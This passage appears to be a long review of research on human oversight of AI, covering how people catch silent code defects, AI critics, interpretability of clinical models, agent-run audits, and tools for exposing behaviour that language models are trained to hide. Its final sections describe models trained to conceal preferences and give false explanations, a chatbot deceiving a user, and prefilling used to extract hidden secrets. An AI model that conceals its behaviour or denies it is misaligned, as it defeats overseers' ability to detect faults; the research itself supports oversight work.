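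Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests for another two, and code with a silent defect for the last two. Code with a silent defect passed the supplied tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

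In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

The researchers traced how far people got with the 71 silent defects for which they had results:

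| Stage reached | Defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Including the four they recognised but failed to fix, they caught 45%. The most common failure was to do some checking but not check anything relevant to the defect. Many people reran an existing example, or told the agent to check its own code without mentioning what might be wrong. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalisation, tried it, and saw the code fail.

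People who missed a defect were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in the code. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had succeeded. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the task where they succeeded (*p* = .014). People also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but they may have spent part of that time fixing it.

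Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but more of them recognised the defect (54%, up from 31%). Learning that they had missed something may have improved their checks, although practice on the first three tasks could have had the same effect.

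A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can follow a recommendation, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) gives requiring an initial decision as an example. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such designs can reduce overreliance. The results of the third apartment-price experiment, in which people estimated every price before hearing about the model, were consistent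 with that finding.

A recent medical trial did not find this benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students, though the paper calls all the participants physicians. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

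The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as another sign that something had gone wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. People who saw the recommendation first caught 65% of the errors in that block, and people who answered first caught 52%. By the end, then, answering first had the opposite effect to the one the researchers predicted, and the difference between the groups changed significantly across the blocks (*p* = .037). Averaged over the whole experiment, the groups did about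 equally well (*p* = .716).

In the answer-first group, people's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. But their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones, so they must have abandoned some right answers for wrong recommendations. Their confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

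One trial with 24 people in each group doesn't overturn the earlier findings. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the result in the last block hard to interpret. But the trial does expose a weakness in having reviewers answer first. They form their own opinion, but they still have to decide whether to trust it over the AI's, and doubts about their own judgement or a high published accuracy figure for the AI can lead them to defer to it.

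### When assistance makes people's errors match the AI's

A second opinion is less useful if it is wrong in the same places as the first. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. In some datasets, people judged whether a chatbot had been deceptive or whether a household robot's plan was dangerous, and in others they answered factual questions.

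Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer as the committee's answer. Without assistance, the committees were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results for individual items show how much their errors overlapped:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
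| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity:

opportunity = Pr(human right, AI wrong).

It is the share of all items on which a human answer would correct the AI. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of items. Dividing the opportunity by the share of items that the AI got wrong gives human accuracy when the AI is wrong:

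Pr(human right | AI wrong) = 12.7 ÷ 34.7, or about 37%.

This measure counts only right answers, like the recovery measure in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't quite a catch rate. The unassisted committees also never saw Sonnet's answer.

Other people judged the same items with one of two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument, without indicating which it rated most likely. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people recognise when Sonnet's top-rated answer was wrong.

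The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to divide each problem into smaller questions. Gemini answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest blank for the person to complete. The person could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
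|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change in human accuracy when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Human accuracy when the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people's ability to give a right answer where the AI had none fell by about two-fifths. The share of all items on which people could correct the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's help, and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's. On unsafe, detailed robot plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of assistance and to 84.9% with the second.

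Neither kind of assistance worked quite as intended. In the dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

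One of the deception items shows how a list can mislead. A chatbot told a user which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, and its answer assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without assistance recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's list included one argument that the earlier reply had implied a gender and another that the later reply was truthful. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the second argument.

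Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, not proof that assistance caused the change. They collected data for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the results can't show which kind is worse. On factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web, although the versions used for comparison could. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's list. Still, with both models, accuracy fell on items the AI got wrong and rose on items it got right, as one would expect if people were adopting the AI's answers.

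The unassisted results also show that a less accurate reviewer can be more useful if their errors overlap less with the model's. If the committees' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13% of items. Both were wrong on 22%, and on about 28% when the committees had Sonnet's list. But Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other (a correlation of 0.60) than with the committees' (0.41). On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall.

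To benefit from this, someone has to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

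### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had more success by withholding the AI's conclusion. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

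The AI fact-checker lost its advantage over people when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest.

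Separate groups then judged the difficult sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's work on screen. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were much more accurate when it was right, reaching about 85%, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong (*p* < .001). The results were better for people who saw only the search results and selected quotations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
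|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

This was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right without making people noticeably worse when it was wrong. That may be partly because the fact-checker sometimes found good evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. The small gain on the AI's errors was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that evidence helped people catch more of them. When people with this help judged the difficult sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the others, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

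By a later round, people from the same pool had become better fact-checkers, raising individual accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall (*p* = .004). Help that suits beginners may therefore hinder people who have learned the task.

Seeing an AI's answers isn't always harmful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right (*p* = .006) and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong (*p* = .213). But when the AI was wrong, people adopted its wrong answer more than half the time.

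### AI critics

An AI can also look for faults in another model's work and describe them to the reviewer. Such criticism seems more useful for catching errors than a second answer, because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. In the coding experiment, a note that the program ignored refunds would have pointed people to the one test that mattered.

The best-known example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). According to Shi and colleagues, people performed better with CriticGPT than alone, but no better than CriticGPT did by itself. This is still an improvement for an organisation that relies on human reviewers, but the result is a weaker argument for keeping the reviewers unless they contribute something that the performance measure leaves out.

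A human reviewer might contribute by rejecting false criticisms. Jain and colleagues point to a trade-off in which more comprehensive critics also report more problems that do not exist, and suggest that a person and an AI together may be harder to fool than either alone. A critic that exaggerates minor flaws may get the same overall score as one that misses serious errors in method, even though the two would leave a human reviewer with very different work to do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) therefore had 45 scientists assess whether individual criticisms of research papers were correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

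Another way to produce criticism is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which people saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided the overreliance that came with a single verdict, but people did no better than without help, even when the fact-checker's own verdict was right. Earlier studies they review found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a text only they can read.

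## Finding systematic faults before a model is used

The reviewers in the previous sections mostly judged single cases in limited time. An investigator who examines a model before anyone uses it can take longer and doesn't have to judge every answer. The investigator looks for systematic faults, because finding one can prevent many wrong outputs.

Knowing how a model works may help people more with finding systematic faults than with checking single answers. Someone who sees a suspicious rule can test the model on inputs that should trigger it, as the researchers in the apartment-price experiments did with the weight on bathrooms. But they first had to recognise that the weight was suspicious, and other experiments suggest that this is the hard part.

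### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Lipton described comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could understand how they worked. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

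The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model trained on such records learns patients' risk of dying with the care they usually get. The hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home, which is very different for asthma patients.

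To see the danger in the rule, an investigator therefore also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that the hospital planned to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under normal care, but would need repair before doctors used it to make treatment decisions.

The project's researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, a simpler model. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

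Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + score(age) + score(asthma) + score(temperature) + …

Here *p* is the patient's probability of death. A doctor can inspect each score as a graph. The age graph adds about 0.35 at age 86 and subtracts about 0.27 below age 50. If the baseline risk is 10% and all the other scores are zero, an 86-year-old's risk is 13.6% and a patient under 50 has a risk of 7.8%. The full model used 46 single facts and ten pairs of facts, and it was slightly more accurate than the unreadable models that the researchers trained for comparison.

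The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Because the scores add up, the researchers could see from this graph the effect on nearly every asthma patient, and they could set the score to zero or redraw the graph. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning method had not produced a rule about it.

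The chest-pain discovery is better evidence for readable models than the asthma one, because by 2015 the researchers already knew about the asthma rule. Anyone who thinks of asthma can test an unreadable model for that rule by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the outputs. With a readable model, people can see all the rules, including those that nobody thought to test.

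That advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That model had more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the six most important ones for each of three patients. Even when a graph is easy to read, the cause of a pattern in it can be unclear. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and the researchers could only guess whether retirement, different treatment of the very old or a quirk of the model was responsible.

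### Snow behind the wolves

Many models are too complex to read in this way, so investigators often rely on explanations of individual outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reported an early success with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to imitate a complex one near a particular input. For a photograph, LIME shows which regions contributed to the model's answer.

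Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever it detected snow. Snow was a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

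No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of this large change may have come from students thinking harder when asked the same question again. The two mistakes also pointed towards snow, which nearly half the students had already suspected. The students needed no special knowledge to see that snow isn't part of a wolf, whereas recognising the asthma rule as dangerous required medical knowledge.

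Another of their experiments shows that explanations can reveal a problem that a test score misses. A classifier that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism scored 94.0% on its original test data but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages, partly because it had learned to recognise authors' names. A second version, made by removing many such words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited on Mechanical Turk were good at picking the second version when they saw explanations of both, although anyone going by the original test score would have picked the first.

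### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when investigators don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images in one category.

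To check whether a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's category, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. People can run this test without an explanation of the model, but only if they already suspect the cue.

The researchers then examined three kinds of explanation:

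- heatmaps;
- concept scores, which estimate how much an output depends on a concept that the investigator chooses, such as a hospital tag;
- rankings of the training images that most influenced an output.

The heatmaps generally highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they were much worse at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it, which would cause false alarms. People could detect the tag problem from the concept scores if they thought to test for the tag, but the scores for other concepts did not indicate a problem.

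Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the cue would not alert an investigator, but their measurements are less clear-cut. When the cue was a tag, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for faulty and sound models, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42, where identical heatmaps would score 1. However, an investigator usually has no sound version of the model for comparison.

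They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
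|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores were less keen on the faulty model than on the sound one. But the median rating of the faulty model fell below 3, the neutral point, only for people who had both the warning and the concept scores. An investigator who is just unenthusiastic about a model may not stop it from going into use.

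These results are compatible with the wolf experiment, in which the students saw the cue, the mistakes it caused and a heatmap that highlighted it. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and concludes, more hopefully, that some of them may detect cues the investigator doesn't know about. It is not yet known whether people would notice what those methods detect.

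### When specialists misread the tools

Professional data scientists can miss a fault even when a readable graph shows it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used a generalised additive model, the type that Caruana, who also worked on this study, had used with colleagues for pneumonia. Others used SHAP scores.

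The researchers had introduced several common problems into the data. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as careless analysts sometimes do when ages are missing. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. They then asked participants specifically about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed one. Another said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

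On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, at most 6% could accurately say what the score on any of the graphs represented.

About half the survey's respondents saw nonsensical explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to put it into use. People with more experience of machine learning read the graphs more accurately and rated the model as less ready for use. The additive model's graphs were easier to read than the SHAP ones.

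Participants in these studies hadn't built the model and had less at stake than a team about to treat patients with it. But they had the relevant training, and the researchers had directed them to a graph with an obvious spike. Caruana and colleagues found faults partly because, when a graph had an odd shape, they asked what in the data could have caused it. For example, they traced a strange heart-rate graph to hospitals recording normal heart rates as zero. Many of the data scientists instead assumed that odd shapes showed something true about income.

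### Telling people where a model fails

Developers can't always fix a known fault. They may lack the data for retraining, or correcting old errors may cause new ones. They can instead tell users which cases the model gets wrong, without explaining how the model works.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who identified fake hotel reviews, types of land in satellite images or species of birds. A simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two groups it handled poorly, such as reviews with many exclamation marks. Some participants saw a note on the items from these groups giving the AI's accuracy for that type.

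In two of the three tasks, people with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate overall than people without the AI, while people with the AI alone were not. However, accuracy with the notes was never significantly different from accuracy with the AI alone. The notes clearly helped people correct errors in one of the six weak groups, which contained two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the notes removed this harm.

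The woodpecker result makes sense because people could tell the birds apart themselves once they knew not to trust the AI. The fake review result is more puzzling. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who knows that the AI is right one time in five on a type of review can be right four times in five by choosing the opposite answer. The notes included this information, but people's accuracy on those reviews did not detectably improve. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people weren't sure whether to override the AI.

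Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for such groups. They first recorded when people relied on an AI and how well those people did without it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. New participants learned these descriptions in a short lesson before working with the AI.

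One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. The AI was right 79.0% of the time. About 50 people in each condition got these results:

| Condition | Accuracy | Chose to use the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | – |
| With the AI | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| With the AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| With the AI and advice on each photograph | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| With the AI, after the lesson, and with advice | 79.9% | 66.5% |

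Only the lesson by itself made people significantly more accurate than having the AI alone (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple tests). Adding advice on when to use the AI made people use it far more often but no more accurate. The study doesn't report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Since people relied on the AI more after the lesson, some of the improvement may have come from accepting more right answers, so it isn't clear that they caught more errors.

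The lesson made no difference when people answered exam questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They were right 75.0% of the time without the lesson and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues think that people may already have been able to tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when it was unsure.

In an earlier study, the same group asked people to work out for themselves where an AI was weak. Only half described the weak areas accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. Knowing where a model fails therefore seems useful, but people can't be relied on to learn this from examples.

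### Readable models or careful testing

These findings bear on a dispute about whether hospitals and courts should use models that nobody can read. Rudin, who proposed building readable models from the start, argued that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. A person checking the explanation may therefore find faults that the model doesn't have and miss ones that it does. Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts, and suggested that, for some important decisions, nobody should use a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists.

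In contrast, the philosopher London (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a medical model needs careful testing for its intended use, and that giving up accuracy to make a model explainable could harm patients. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked and still use lithium without fully understanding it, while some treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful.

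The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Rudin's rule applies when a readable model is just as accurate, and London objects to sacrificing accuracy. Rudin and London differ most over what protects people from an undiscovered fault. The asthma rule is hard to catch by testing because it improved predictions on the hospital records. Running the model silently alongside doctors wouldn't have exposed it either, because asthma patients would still have received intensive care. Reading the model was safer and less expensive than a trial that followed its advice, which could have exposed the rule only by sending high-risk patients home.

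The data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38 show that trained people can fail to recognise a fault even when a readable model puts it in plain view. An organisation that can do both should read the model to decide what to test, then run the tests even if the rules look sensible.

### An audit by queries alone

An AI agent can also search for faults by sending a model thousands of invented inputs and comparing the outputs. Liu and Yang tested this in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the agent (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, 2026). Their results don't show what a person would find.

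They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a large clinical trial, and made three flawed copies of each. Every copy had one of these flaws:

- it predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, for example showing a 50% risk as 27%;
- it reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma rule;
- it contained an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

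GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones were flawed. It could write code to query a model but could not see inside it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (96%), usually in well under half an hour, and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

These flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The agent had to work out which patients or inputs were affected, but unlike the unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, it was told what kinds of fault to look for. Liu and Yang wrote a conventional program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew what they had planted and gave the program a list of risk factors. Unlike a language model, a stroke model also cannot respond to questions about a tendency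 by denying it.

The agent's reports contained many other supposed problems. Liu and Yang checked 1,089 of them against the models:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present, but below the size required to pass | 412 |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the 655 failures described something the model really did, but it was often trivial. The agent also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on unflawed models. A person who received these lists would still have to decide which items mattered, although a program could first remove any that didn't match the model's behavior.

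Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect. Of the 601 that the agent found in the unflawed models, only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. So an accurate description of a model can still be misleading about medicine. Checking against later patients can also miss faults, since the asthma rule would have passed.

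In six more runs, the agent could also see the weights of the two small, unflawed neural networks. This improved its description of them only slightly: it accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% when the agent used queries alone. Liu and Yang did not give it the weights of any flawed model, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them would have helped it find a fault.

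## Using interpretability tools to uncover behaviour a language model hides

Some faults are hard to find because the model denies them, as with the shopping assistant that favours one manufacturer. Researchers hope that tools that examine a model's internal workings will help here, because a model that acts on a preference must represent it somewhere.

### Planting a behaviour to test a tool

To find out whether a tool helps, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They train an ordinary language model to behave in a particular way, then train it not to admit this. Investigators who don't know the behaviour try to identify it, some with the tool and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the tool helps.

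*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model acting as investigator could guess the secrets other models were hiding. One of those models gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it.

Most recent tests also use AI investigators, so the results mainly show what AI agents can do with these tools. Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times on the same model, while a team of people can investigate it only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

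### Five ways to look inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. White-box tools use these activations or the model's weights, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

The logit lens is one of the simplest white-box tools. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens would have scored highest at that point. A word may score highly there even if the model never writes it.

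A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. It approximates a list of activations *h* as

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token, so an investigator has only a few features to examine. People or language models label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

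Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of the input affects the output. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and let Δ be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". For each token *t*, the investigator calculates

*s*ₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂*e*ₜ‖,

where *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. A large value means that a small change to those numbers would change Δ a lot. Relevance patching, or RelP, modifies this calculation to produce a different relevance score for each token.

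Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. For example, an investigator can subtract the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one, add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes, and check whether the output changes.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some examples asked about instructions the other model had received, and others asked for the words just before or after a passage. The oracles then worked on models they had not been trained to read. On the models that hinted at a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

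An activation oracle can answer a question correctly without uncovering anything hidden. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an investigator could have learned as much by reading the text.

### When a simple prompt would have worked

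White-box tools helped the investigator in Cywiński and colleagues' test, but black-box methods helped more. The most effective method was prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues it. The models had learned to deny their secrets when asked, but often revealed them when the reply already began as an admission.

This makes it hard to interpret the success of a white-box tool. If good prompting can extract a secret, an investigator with the tool may do better than one with weak prompts even though the tool provides nothing that better prompts would not. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

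0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *D* is the record of inputs the investigator has tried and the model's answers;
- *V* is the explanation that the investigator gets from the model;
- *W* is the output of the white-box tool;
- *X* is a new input, and *Y* is the model's answer to it, either 0 or 1;
- Acc\* is the best accuracy that any method could achieve at predicting *Y* from *X* and the information in brackets;
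- *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*.

The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore the tool. For the upper limit, let η be the probability that *Y* = 1 given *D*, *V* and *X*. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. If the tool's output changes η to η′, average accuracy can rise by no more than the average of |η′ − η|. Pinsker's inequality limits each change in terms of the information that *W* provides, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

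If the model's explanation states its rule completely and correctly, anyone can work out *Y* from *V* and *X*. The mutual information is then zero, so no white-box tool can improve on the best prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman similarly argue that an explanation calculated from an input and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has both.

When there is something left to learn, the limit allows even a little information to improve accuracy noticeably. This kind of information is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. A tool that provides 0.005 nats could improve accuracy by up to √0.0025, or five percentage points, though the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The formula also applies to ideal predictors. A real investigator might benefit from a tool that repeats known information in a more convenient form, or do worse because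 the tool is distracting.

### Rules with true, false and missing explanations

Zhong and colleagues designed their experiment, Pando, to control what an investigator could learn without looking inside a model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request broke a policy. Each input had ten facts, and each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. For example, a model might recommend a car only if it had leather seats and cost less than a certain amount.

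A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, and another third to give no explanation. The rest learned to give a confident but false explanation that named none of the facts in the real rule. For example, a model might say that a decision depended on the car's brand when it depended on the seats and price.

An AI investigator saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, and in most conditions the output of one tool for those inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 other inputs. The researchers measured how often the result matched the model's actual decision:

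| Information besides the ten inputs and decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
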